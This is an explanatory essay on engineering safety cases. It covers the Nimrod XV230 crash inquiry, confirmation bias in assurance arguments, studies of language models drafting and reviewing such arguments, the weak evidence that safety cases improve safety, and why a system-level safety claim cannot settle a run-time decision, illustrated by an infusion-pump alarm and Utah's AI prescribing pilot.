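Professional review can miss a lot too. BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for cars and other critical equipment, prepared six assurance cases for the same product between 2010 and 2016, and auditors accepted them all. For the 2018 certificate, its engineers switched to a method of systematically looking for reasons to doubt each claim, and found more than twenty problems that everyone had missed. This is the company's own account, and a fresh look by any method might have found some of the problems, but it is still strong evidence that an argument can pass an audit and contain mistakes.

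One likely reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of it. To counter it, DeepMind's reviewers followed the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was unsafe.

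Experts also disagree about whether a criticism is any good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed ratings that two safety experts had given to AI-generated defeaters. For each one, the experts scored how well it stated what was wrong, where, and why. Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

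A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For a car's adaptive cruise control, the experts gave the same score for "why" to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement, so kappa was slightly negative, at −0.024. The highest kappa on any question was 0.442. Kappa can exaggerate disagreement when most scores are the same, as they were here, but the experts still disagreed on 33 of the 75 defeaters, so they were not applying a common standard.

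Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to do the scoring instead, and it agreed with each expert more closely than the experts agreed with each other. But the software learned from the defeaters that both experts had scored the same, so it can make scoring more consistent without making it more correct.

### Are safety cases human-authored?

Engineers have long used software to draw diagrams of safety arguments, and they increasingly use it to write the arguments. People still do most of the reasoning, but how much they do depends on the kind of software they use.

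The simplest kind of software fills in argument patterns, and the person who wrote the pattern has done all the reasoning. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang used language models to do this for the part of a driverless-car system that predicts how other road users will move.

Other tools build an argument from an engineering model, which is a machine-readable description of the system's parts and how they connect. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) describes a research tool that takes a top claim, a system description, the available evidence and a library of "theories", each of which justifies one kind of argument step. The tool assembles these into a complete tree and can identify evidence that no claim uses. Reviewers can then concentrate on whether each theory is valid and applies to the system. But if the engineers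 left a component out of the model, the argument will leave it out too.

Software can also convert a machine-checked proof into an argument. Each intermediate result becomes a claim, and each premise becomes an assumption that somebody has to justify.

Tools that reason about claims need them in a formal language, and translating them can introduce errors. Bloomfield had Google's Gemini Pro translate 285 claims from real safety cases into short logical statements, and then back into English. The meaning survived in 249 of them and was lost or changed in the other 36, about 13%. One translation dropped "internal and external" from "internal and external non-nominal conditions", which could matter a great deal to anyone checking that the case covers both. Translating back into English doesn't reveal every mistake. If the model first turns "performed" into "adequate", it will translate "adequate"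 back correctly, and the English will look fine to anyone who doesn't compare it with the original.

Language models can also draft the argument from scratch. Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, tested this on a wildfire detection system that must meet the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. They gave the model Qwen3-Coder-30B a legal requirement and a short description of the product. The model searched the company's documents, refined its searches based on what it found, and wrote an argument in the CAE form. It produced 70 security cases.

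Of the 356 items of evidence in these cases, 307 (86%) cited a source in the company's records, which a reviewer can look up. Ikhwantri and colleagues stress that this figure measures only whether a citation exists, not whether the document supports the claim. They see the 49 items without a source as a sign of gaps in the company's documents, but some may instead come from failed searches or have been made up by the model.

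They also built an automatic checker to judge whether one statement supports another, and trained it on the model's own cases. It was right on 88% of 24 examples from an independent audit. But the company's product owner, a co-author of the paper, judged at most half of the checker's decisions technically correct in any setting they tried. Both samples were small, so neither figure is good evidence of how the checker would perform on another product.

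*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) surveyed 14 earlier works for NASA and concluded that none had shown that language models write or review these arguments effectively. Some researchers had quizzed models on notation, although the answers are in online manuals. Others checked whether a model could reproduce an argument or a list of defeaters that people had written. In one such test, on an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, a model fully identified more than half of the defeaters. But the examples were older than the models' training data, so the models may have seen the answers. Most were also small academic examples, with far less detail than a real aircraft's safety assessment.

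### Language models as reviewers

In 2016, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues proposed software for finding fallacies in safety arguments, because manual review needs expensive experts (*Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*). Language models have made the idea much easier to try. Yu and colleagues asked four of them to review four assurance cases, using each of the four stages in the GSN standard. They tried three styles of prompt and repeated every test five times, which produced 960 reviews.

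One of the researchers then scored every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The averages below are for the most detailed prompts, which gave the models step-by-step instructions and an example of a finished review. "Coherent" here means free of invented or nonsensical content.

| Model | Informative | Coherent | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
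| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

All four models gave good explanations, but these were much more informative than useful. The models sometimes referred to parts of the argument that did not exist, and missed goals that had no support. They also listed documents as missing when the researchers just hadn't supplied them. When the models graded the cases, their grades agreed about as often as chance would predict.

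One of the four cases was for a patient-controlled painkiller pump, much like the one in the earlier example. Two of its goals accidentally had the same label, G3. The over-infusion goal had nothing supporting it, while the under-infusion goal had a full argument. DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged the over-infusion goal as lacking evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged both goals, so a developer who trusted it would have wasted time on a branch that was already complete.

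Models may be more helpful for suggesting doubts than for grading. Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to find defeaters in a report on HARDENS, a project that built demonstration protection software for a nuclear reactor. Their lists contained about 40 defeaters, from which he estimated a total of about 70 using the fish-tagging formula. He does not take the figure seriously, partly because models with similar training data tend to miss the same things. Neither model found the defeater he considered most important, although they named its general type. He found the dialogue helpful for his own understanding but also "somewhat addictive", and warned that it can take the place of thinking.

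When one language model checks another, it can also give higher scores than a human reviewer would. Ikhwantri and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct score the explanations that a weak version of their checker gave for its decisions. The product owner gave the explanations about 2 out of 5, but Qwen gave them about 3.2, apparently because they read well.

These results probably understate what current models can do. Yu and colleagues' models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Qwen3-Coder-30B is a small model that the company could run on its own computers to keep its documents private. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable, and are likely to miss fewer unsupported goals and invent fewer details. But even a better model cannot check a test report it has not been given, or find a hazard in documents that don't mention it.

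### Who answers for a drafted claim?

A company that submits a claim drafted by software is still making that claim. The rules on safety cases assign the duty to a licence holder, a manufacturer or a named person, who keeps that duty when software does the drafting. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that the organisation act as the author of its own safety case and take responsibility for it.

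Using software to draft a safety case could change how well its signatories understand it. Bloomfield points out that British nuclear regulation treats a safety case partly as a way for a company to show that it understands its hazards. Some of the work of writing one is paperwork, which software can usefully remove. Through the rest of the work, engineers discover problems such as nobody knowing how old the ward's batteries are. If a model writes a plausible sentence about the batteries, the engineers may never ask about their age.

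Having a person approve the draft only partly solves this. Graydon and Lehman note that supervising a machine's argument is a different task from writing one, and researchers don't know how well people do it. They suggest comparing language models both with unaided work and with cheaper help for human authors, such as a checklist of common defeaters. They also doubt that the savings are large, because "the thinking is the hard part," not the typing.

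Drafting with a model could also make the regulator's job harder, because a developer could produce a much longer case for the same money and the regulator would have to read it. If the regulator reviewed it with a similar model, that model might miss the errors the first one made, just as separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Software is safer for jobs where a person can quickly check the result, such as finding broken references or unused evidence. An engineer who signs the case should be able to explain, without the model's help, why each piece of evidence supports the claim above it.

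## Do safety cases make systems safer?

The safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, is the best-documented example of people signing an argument they could not have explained. The manufacturer, an independent adviser and the Ministry of Defence all approved it. In September 2006, the year after they finished it, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who investigated for the government, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident.

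### A hot pipe and a fuel overflow

XV230 was the first Nimrod to enter RAF service, in October 1969. Over the next twenty years, manufacturers made three design decisions that together allowed the fire. In about 1969, Hawker Siddeley fitted a cross-feed duct, which carried hot air for starting the engines. In about 1979, British Aerospace added an air-conditioning unit that drew hot air from the same duct, and in about 1989 it made the in-flight refuelling equipment permanent. The duct could reach about 400 degrees and ran through the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment low in the fuselage.

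On 2 September 2006, XV230 refuelled from a tanker aircraft over Helmand province. Haddon-Cave (2013) described what followed in a speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. Within 90 seconds of the end of refuelling, the crew received almost simultaneous warnings of fire in the bomb bay and of smoke or hydraulic mist near the tail. The cabin lost pressure, and a camera operator reported flames behind the starboard engines. The pilots turned towards Kandahar. Six minutes after the first fire warning, the pilot of another aircraft saw XV230 explode at about 3,000 feet. The crew could not have reached the fire, and no automatic system covered that part of the fuselage.

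Enemy forces nearby cut short the examination of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so investigators had to work from photographs and the recovered recording equipment. An RAF Board of Inquiry concluded that fuel had collected in the dry bay and that the hot duct had ignited it. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling, and that a leaking pipe coupling was the next most likely source.

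If he was right about the overflow, no part of the aircraft had failed. The Military Aviation Authority, which now regulates British military aircraft, makes this point in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*. A relief valve further forward released the excess fuel and the duct was hot, both as designed. The fuel could run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through the joints. To find this hazard, analysts had to ask what could get into the bay, not only which parts might break.

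### Three approvals

BAE Systems, which had grown out of British Aerospace, wrote the first two phases of the safety case, starting in 2001. The ministry's Nimrod project team did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. New regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, while this work was under way.

The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists several errors in the result:

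| Statement in the safety case | Actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only while the engines were starting | The duct was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in some areas and was missing from some parts |
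| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

The safety case also missed the route from the relief valve to the bay, although earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape from the valve and get back into the fuselage.

Much of the analysis was unfinished. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, which covered a fire caused by the cross-feed duct. For many of the open hazards, the company had written only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the misleading impression that the job was complete, and that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left Open or Unclassified.

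QinetiQ should have checked BAE Systems' work. It sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project, without adequate supervision. It did not read the reports carefully either before it signed. It then had to finish the remaining hazard assessments itself, and it classified H73 as "Tolerable". In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave recalled that the parties had handed over and signed off the "completed" case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

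The three approvals were not independent, because the ministry relied on BAE Systems to have done the analysis and on QinetiQ to have checked it. They therefore provided less assurance than three independent approvals would have. Another warning came in November 2004, when the air-conditioning unit's duct ruptured on a different Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

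### "Safe anyway"

According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise to document what they thought they already knew. An analyst who expects to find nothing wrong has little reason to inspect the aircraft and check whether the fire suppression system exists.

The 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it looked. The Nimrod was fitted with permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, so by 2001 the RAF had only about 12 years' experience of the design that caught fire. From the late 1990s the RAF flew the aircraft harder, over Kosovo and later Afghanistan and Iraq, as the airframes aged. Like the infusion pump that went home with the patient, the Nimrod was now being used in different conditions, and engineers could infer little about its safety in them from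 its early record.

The aircrew and mechanics at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, could have corrected several of the errors in minutes. None of them had helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. It was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

Haddon-Cave also counts financial pressure and reorganisation as a significant cause of the accident. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes how the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% over about five years. In 1998, an official team warned that the Nimrod force was trying to keep up its old level of flying with far fewer people. The ministry dismissed this as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

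This makes the Nimrod weaker evidence against safety cases in general, because an overstretched organisation with no safety case might have missed the same hazard. But the Nimrod's safety case also added a danger. As the Military Aviation Authority points out, anyone who read that the bay had fire suppression would have had less reason to keep worrying about a fire there.

### What the ministry changed

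Haddon-Cave recommended keeping the safety case but changing who wrote it and how. The armed forces or their regulator would write it instead of paying industry to, and front-line crews and mechanics would have a major role. Each type of aircraft would have one concise document for its whole life, backed by a single risk register. He wanted to rename the safety case a "Risk Case" to remind everyone that its purpose was "managing risk, not assuming safety".

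He also described a dozen faults he had found in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the equipment wrote very long documents, partly to justify their fees. Trivial hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked whether people had followed the process instead of whether the argument was right. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints several years earlier, during his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash.

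The government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, as Haddon-Cave noted in a statement that December. The new name did not last, and the military regulator still calls the document a safety case. One of the mistakes the review had described also persisted in the ministry. The regulator found that many military safety cases were still stores of evidence with nothing to connect the evidence to the claim. It commissioned research on the subject, and in 2016, seven years after the review, the researchers recommended that the rules clearly define a safety case built around an argument.

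### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

Haddon-Cave believes that safety cases are "invaluable" when people use them properly. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the best-known critic of safety cases and doubts the method itself. Her critical papers include *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). According to Hawkins, one of her main objections is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias.

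The question engineers are asked affects what they look for. An engineer asked to argue that a fuel bay is safe might cite the insulation specification and move on, but the same engineer asked how the bay could catch fire has to check whether the insulation is still there. Leveson has also suggested that the bias spreads to the regulator, who reads the developer's argument and adopts its way of thinking instead of challenging it.

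A related complaint is that writing safety cases takes time that engineers could spend on the system itself. *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, published by the MIT Energy Initiative, describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe, and cites the Nimrod as an example.

Defenders of safety cases reply that any company seeking approval wants to pass, whatever kind of document it submits. In a 2014 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin, of the University of Bielefeld, asked why confirmation bias did not afflict civil aviation's DERs "in spades". DERs are engineers authorised to approve designs for the US aviation regulator, and they do so without a safety case of the British kind. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message on the same list, reports that some companies present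 the same evidence for the same equipment under both systems. Its author had seen no systematic difference in how assessors approached the evidence.

These replies are personal impressions, and an assessor may not notice a bias that he shares. But they do show a gap in Leveson's argument. It depends on safety cases producing more bias than the alternatives, and nobody has measured whether they do. The mailing-list author thinks fixed rules can create biases too. His example is a route in the electronics standard IEC 61508 that accepts old software for a new use as "proven in use" on what he considers weak evidence. The people who thought the Nimrod was safe anyway had reasoned in much the same way. In Leveson's favour, a test with a definite pass mark leaves less room for wishful interpretation than a prose argument.

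Another response, proposed by John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York, is to change the central claim of a safety case from "the system is safe" to "the risks are controlled", and to identify where the controls are inadequate. Haddon-Cave adopted their view. The new wording is an improvement, but it would not have saved XV230 by itself. "Tolerable" was already a judgement about risk, and the ministry's team applied it to H73 without good grounds. The requirement to list inadequate controls is more useful, because a project team that leaves the list empty has to defend the surprising claim that every control is adequate.

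Engineers can also search for evidence against their own case. The British defence standard now calls for this, and BlackBerry QNX found more than twenty overlooked problems when it tried. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors that the attitude should be "assume it's unsafe until proven safe". Several of the faults that its guidance lists from real nuclear safety cases look like confirmation bias. Authors play down difficulties in what ONR calls a "good news culture". They use expert judgement where they lack evidence, and the experts usually find that no more work or money is needed. In one kind of error, authors assume in an early section, without support, that two safety systems are far enough apart to survive the same fire, then treat this as a fact in later sections.

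ONR's list shows that the bias exists even where a strong regulator reads the argument, but not how common it is, because ONR does not give the number of cases with each fault. Deliberately searching for counter-evidence is the best of these replies because it changes what engineers do as well as what they write. But it works only if the people who find a problem can delay approval.

### The case for stricter rules

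Alan Wassyng and three colleagues raised a different objection in *Software Certification: Is There a Case against Safety Cases?* (2011). According to *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021), they argued that engineers might do more good by developing and following highly prescriptive standards for each field. They also wanted stronger review and inspection, and pointed to civil engineering as a model.

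The Nimrod gives this objection some support. A rule could have banned exposed surfaces hot enough to ignite fuel from any compartment that fuel could enter, unless the compartment had fire suppression. Under that rule, an inspector could have failed the dry bay in an afternoon by looking at it, however well BAE Systems wrote the safety case, and nobody would have had to estimate how often couplings leaked.

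One reply is that rules lag behind new technology. Habli and colleagues describe the McDermid Square, a diagram from the 2007 edition of the British defence standard. According to the diagram, a familiar solution to a familiar problem needs little argument. As either becomes more novel, the developer needs a more extensive argument, more evidence and more independent checking.

For civil airliners, the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline each justify the safety of their own part. The Military Aviation Authority thinks this works because airlines fly in a stable and well-understood context. A military aircraft's context varies much more, so one owner has to bring the arguments together.

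Haddon-Cave adds that compliance can also give false comfort, because people who have followed every rule may concentrate on the process and stop thinking about the problem. The warning is fair, but it applies equally to safety cases, since he found that many people wrote them only to comply.

Wassyng's proposal is therefore strongest for known hazards in familiar machines, where a safety case can cite the rule and the inspection. Nobody yet knows which rules would be sufficient for a neural network that steers a car. His call for stronger inspection applies to both kinds of system, because QinetiQ could have approved a checklist without reading it as easily as it approved the safety case.

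### What researchers have measured

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins conclude that the "empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak", although they work at the University of York, where much of the theory of safety cases began. They found many papers on how to draw, automate and review safety arguments, but very few on whether using safety cases makes systems safer. They could have missed studies, because their paper is a critical discussion of the literature and not a systematic search.

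They also think that "do safety cases work?" is the wrong question, because a company could spend the same money on other safety work, such as more testing. A safety case could help a little and still be a poor choice if the other work would have helped more.

The main study they found is *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), which Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill wrote for NASA. The three researchers reviewed publications and interviewed people who use assurance cases. They extracted seven claims about the benefits:

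- Assurance cases succeed where they are suitable.
- They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
- They allocate responsibility better.
- They organise information more effectively.
- They deal with modern certification problems.
- They are an efficient route to certification.
- They are a practical way to establish due diligence.

None of the seven claims is that systems with assurance cases have fewer accidents. Most are about running a project or getting approval, and a company could get all of those benefits even if its product were dangerous. The first claim is also hard to disprove, because a defender can say that any project that failed was unsuitable.

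The evidence for these claims is limited too. Habli and colleagues point out that the publications contained little systematic measurement and the interviewees were reporting on their own work. People who have spent months on a safety case may sincerely overestimate its value. The interviews are still useful because they record what engineers believe the method does, which later studies can test. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) notes that little was known even about safety experts' views of the method's benefits and difficulties.

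Graydon tried to make claims about the benefits of safety cases easier to test in *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases* (2020). In each hypothesis, one kind of argument gives a particular person more of a particular benefit than an alternative does. For example, a researcher could test whether a diagram helps a regulator find missing evidence faster than prose does. Habli and colleagues object that these hypotheses leave out the type of system and the setting, which may affect the result more than the style of argument does.

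Reports on large projects, such as one from 2000 about the Channel Tunnel's safety authority, give more detail but are no easier to generalise from. Habli and colleagues call them "little more than detailed anecdotes". Combining the reports would not help much, because they cover very different systems and present results in very different ways.

*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviews how six British industries use safety cases and considers whether hospitals should copy them. It recommends that hospitals use safety cases to set out their risks, and not as a regulatory tool for demonstrating acceptable safety. The review compares practices and does not measure harm to patients, so the recommendation is a judgement about what would transfer well. For health software, English rules already go further and require a safety case.

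Accident inquiries such as Haddon-Cave's go much deeper than any of these studies, but they examine only failures. If a mechanic had read a draft of the Nimrod safety case in 2003 and pointed out that the duct stayed hot in flight, engineers might have insulated it properly and prevented the fire, and there would have been no inquiry. Relying on inquiries therefore makes safety cases look worse than they are, while relying on success stories from companies that sell or use them has the opposite effect.

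### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Serious accidents are too rare to give a quick answer. Suppose that an industry has had one disaster every ten years on average, at random intervals, and then begins to require safety cases. If nothing improved, the chance of getting through the next 30 years without a disaster would be

e^(−30/10) = e^(−3) ≈ 0.05

so it would take about 30 clean years to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Now suppose that safety cases really did halve the rate. The chance of 30 clean years would still be only

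e^(−30/20) = e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22

In more than three out of four such industries, at least one disaster would spoil the record, although the policy had worked very well.

Researchers can count smaller events instead, such as fuel leaks, which are much more common. But a new reporting system may increase the number of recorded leaks while the real number falls. Small events can also have different causes from disasters.

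Even a clear improvement in safety would not show that safety cases caused it, because governments tend to introduce them as part of a larger reform. The safety case was only one of Lord Cullen's many recommendations after the Piper Alpha disaster. After the Nimrod review, the Ministry of Defence changed its approach to safety cases, but it also created a new regulator, gave named officers new responsibilities, set up an accident investigation branch and re-examined its dealings with contractors. If British military aircraft became safer over the next decade, nobody could say how much of the improvement came from better safety cases.

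There is no natural comparison group for testing whether safety cases make systems safer. A company will not pay to develop the same aircraft twice, once with a safety case and once without. Researchers could compare countries or industries with different rules, but these also differ in their technology, inspectors and working culture. Few safety cases are public, and companies often cannot share their data.

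The line between the safety case and the rest of the safety work is also unclear. If engineers find a hazard by running a simulation, some people would credit the safety case with the discovery because they count the simulation as part of it, while others would count the simulation only as an input.

Most rival methods also lack proof that they work. Habli and colleagues note that researchers haven't established whether most safety activities are effective or worth their cost. This lack of proof is a weak reason to abandon safety cases for a fixed standard that is no better tested, but a stronger reason not to add expensive new notations and tools on the assumption that they must help.

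### Better studies

Habli and colleagues want researchers to start with a theory of how a safety case is supposed to improve safety, and then check its steps. For example, writing the argument might make engineers notice a contradiction, the contradiction might change the designers' minds, and they might then change the system. Researchers can observe each step within a few years, without waiting for a crash. If engineers notice contradictions but designers ignore them, researchers also learn where the method fails.

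They recommend comparing rival theories of what safety cases do, including unfavourable ones. One theory is that writing the argument improves the design. Another is that it takes up the safety team's time and makes everybody overconfident. Researchers could look for evidence that distinguishes the two, such as whether engineers ask more or fewer questions about a hazard once the argument covers it.

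Their worked example is a study of aircraft software that would compare a safety case drawn in Goal Structuring Notation with a detailed hazard log and with the records that the airborne software standard DO-178C requires. The researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to find out how well engineers understood how software failures contribute to hazards. They would then count safety events caused by the software over five years of operation.

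Safety cases may help some systems more than others. Habli and colleagues suggest testing whether a clearer and more rigorous safety argument makes very little difference to conventional wheel-braking software but reduces safety events in software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. If both predictions held, Wassyng's doubts about safety cases would be justified for familiar systems but not for new ones.

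Such a study would be expensive, and Habli and colleagues are not sure that industry would pay for it. They think observing real projects is more practical than running controlled experiments. An observer could record every design change during a project and what prompted it. If the safety case led to no changes, these notes could help show whether the design was already good or nobody had really looked for problems.

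A small experiment could answer a narrower question much more cheaply. Researchers could give several teams the same design with known hazards hidden in it. Some teams would write a safety case, some would try to prove the system unsafe, and others would work through a prescriptive checklist, all with the same number of hours. Counting the hazards each team found would test Leveson's and Wassyng's objections directly. The result would apply only to design flaws the researchers had thought of, and to engineers who knew they were in an experiment. The experiment would also lack the deadlines and unhappy customers of real projects, which caused much of what went wrong with the Nimrod's safety case.

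## Why does a safety case not settle an individual decision at run time?

Suppose that the infusion pump's hazard log is complete, the reviewers of its safety case missed nothing, and the top claim is true. If a check on the drug's flow sounds an alarm, a nurse has to decide whether to stop the infusion, and she could read the whole safety case without learning whether she should.

The top claim covers all use of the pump on surgical wards, whereas the nurse is deciding about one infusion. If the manufacturer has shown that no more than one infusion in 10,000 delivers a dangerous overdose, the claim is still true when 100 infusions in a million do, and it doesn't identify which 100. The nurse also has information that the engineers could not have had when they wrote the claim, such as the alarm, the patient's breathing and what happened to this pump during the day.

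Claims about AI systems can take the same form. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagine a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write software for robots that work beside people. The safety case's top claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. A director could use this claim to decide whether to deploy the agent, but a programmer could not use it to decide whether to accept a particular code change. If the agent wrote 10,000 changes in those three months, the average risk per change would be below about 1 in 100 million, but a change to a robot's emergency brake would be riskier than average.

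Assurance cases mainly support decisions to commission a system or a service, according to *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020). A claim about all of a system's use suits these decisions because they cover all of that use.

### The alarm in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. One infusion in 10,000 develops a fault that would deliver a dangerous overdose. The flow check catches 99% of these faults, but it also raises a false alarm in 1% of normal infusions. A million infusions would then divide as follows:

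| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty infusions | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Normal infusions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result for a single alarm:

0.0001 × 0.99 / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

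An alarm therefore raises the probability of a fault from 0.01% to about 1%. If there is no alarm, it falls to about one in a million.

A 1% chance of a fault may or may not be a good reason to stop. Let p be the probability of a fault, M the harm from missing one, and S the harm from a needless stop. If stopping prevents the overdose entirely, the expected harm is p × M for carrying on and (1 − p) × S for stopping. The nurse should stop the pump only if

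p × M > (1 − p) × S

which, after an alarm, means

M / S > (1 − p) / p = 9,999 / 99 = 101

In other words, a missed fault has to be more than 101 times as harmful as a needless stop.

For an opioid it usually will be, because an overdose can kill, while a needless stop leaves the patient in pain until someone restarts the pump. But some intensive-care drugs keep up blood pressure, and interrupting one for even a few minutes can be dangerous. For one of those, the ratio could be well below 101, and the nurse might do better to check the line while the drug kept flowing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on AI systems that act through physical machines, points out that an immediate stop can also be hazardous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load.

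The top claim supplies at most one number in this calculation, the 1 in 10,000. The flow check's 99% and 1% come from tests of the check, which may appear lower in the safety case. The two harms depend on the drug and the patient.

Even the 1 in 10,000 may be the wrong figure for this pump, because it is an average. Suppose that 5,000 of the million infusions use a recently dropped pump, and that the pump is faulty in 1 in 100 of these. Then 50 of the 100 faults occur in those 5,000 infusions, and the other 50 occur in the remaining 995,000. The claim is still true, although a dropped pump is about 200 times as likely to be faulty as any other. If the nurse knows that a porter dropped this pump in the afternoon, the alarm raises the probability of a fault from 1% to 50%. She should stop the pump if a missed fault is even slightly worse than a needless stop.

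The claim also gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. Engineers who are unsure of the rate assume a high one to reduce the risk of approving a dangerous pump. If the true rate were one fault in a million infusions, the chance of a fault after an alarm would be only about 1 in 10,000, and stopping would be right only if a missed fault were at least about 10,000 times as harmful as a needless stop. A nurse who relied on the engineers' cautious figure would stop too many infusions, which also harms patients.

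### What can change after approval

Even with more accurate figures, the nurse would still have several problems. One is that an assumption in the safety case may be false at that moment without anyone knowing. If both nurses on the ward spend half an hour resuscitating another patient, the manufacturer's assumption that one will reach the pump within five minutes is false during that time. The nurses have probably never read the safety case, so they don't know that it relied on one of them being free. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists other changes that can undermine a well-supported claim during operation, including changes in software, calibration and human behavior.

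The evidence also predates the event. Engineers can measure how batteries of this type age, but their tests cannot show how this battery has aged since the hospital bought it. A related problem is that the same command can have different physical effects depending on the circumstances, which the survey calls the "action-consequence gap". A rate of morphine that was safe for a patient at noon may be dangerous at midnight if a doctor has prescribed a sedative in between.

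There is also no time for a review. Six people spent four person-months examining Google DeepMind's safety case. The nurse has a minute or two, and a robot arm about to hit somebody must stop within a fraction of a second. The survey leaves collisions and losses of balance to automatic protection because people react too slowly. It reserves decisions that involve ambiguity, permission or serious consequences for people, when there is enough time.

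Finally, the safety case is written before the event, so it cannot include which patient is in the bed, what rate the nurse typed or what the flow sensor is reading. For robots, the survey proposes a separate check, called runtime admission, before each use of a capability. The check covers the robot's configuration and health, the conditions around it, whether it has the necessary permission and supervision, whether its fallback is available, and whether the evidence still applies. A robot that passed its tests in an empty workspace might have to slow down near a person, or not move at all if a safety sensor has failed.

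### Permitting a prescriber and approving a prescription

Utah is running a pilot in which doctors gradually stop approving a medical AI system's individual decisions. The system, made by Nolla Health, diagnoses acne in adults and prescribes creams and other skin treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily afterwards. After that, doctors review only a weekly sample. The year-long pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

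The state's own account differs in its details. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage. Later reviews are weekly and then monthly, with a final sample of at least 10%. In both accounts, doctors start by deciding on each prescription and end by checking whether the system as a whole still works well.

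Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a contract with Nolla Health, the state relaxes certain rules for the company and expressly declines to endorse or approve its use of AI. The contract refers to a "proposal and safety protocol", and the permission it grants is not a safety case. But like the approval of a safety case, this permission allows a system to operate without approving anything the system produces.

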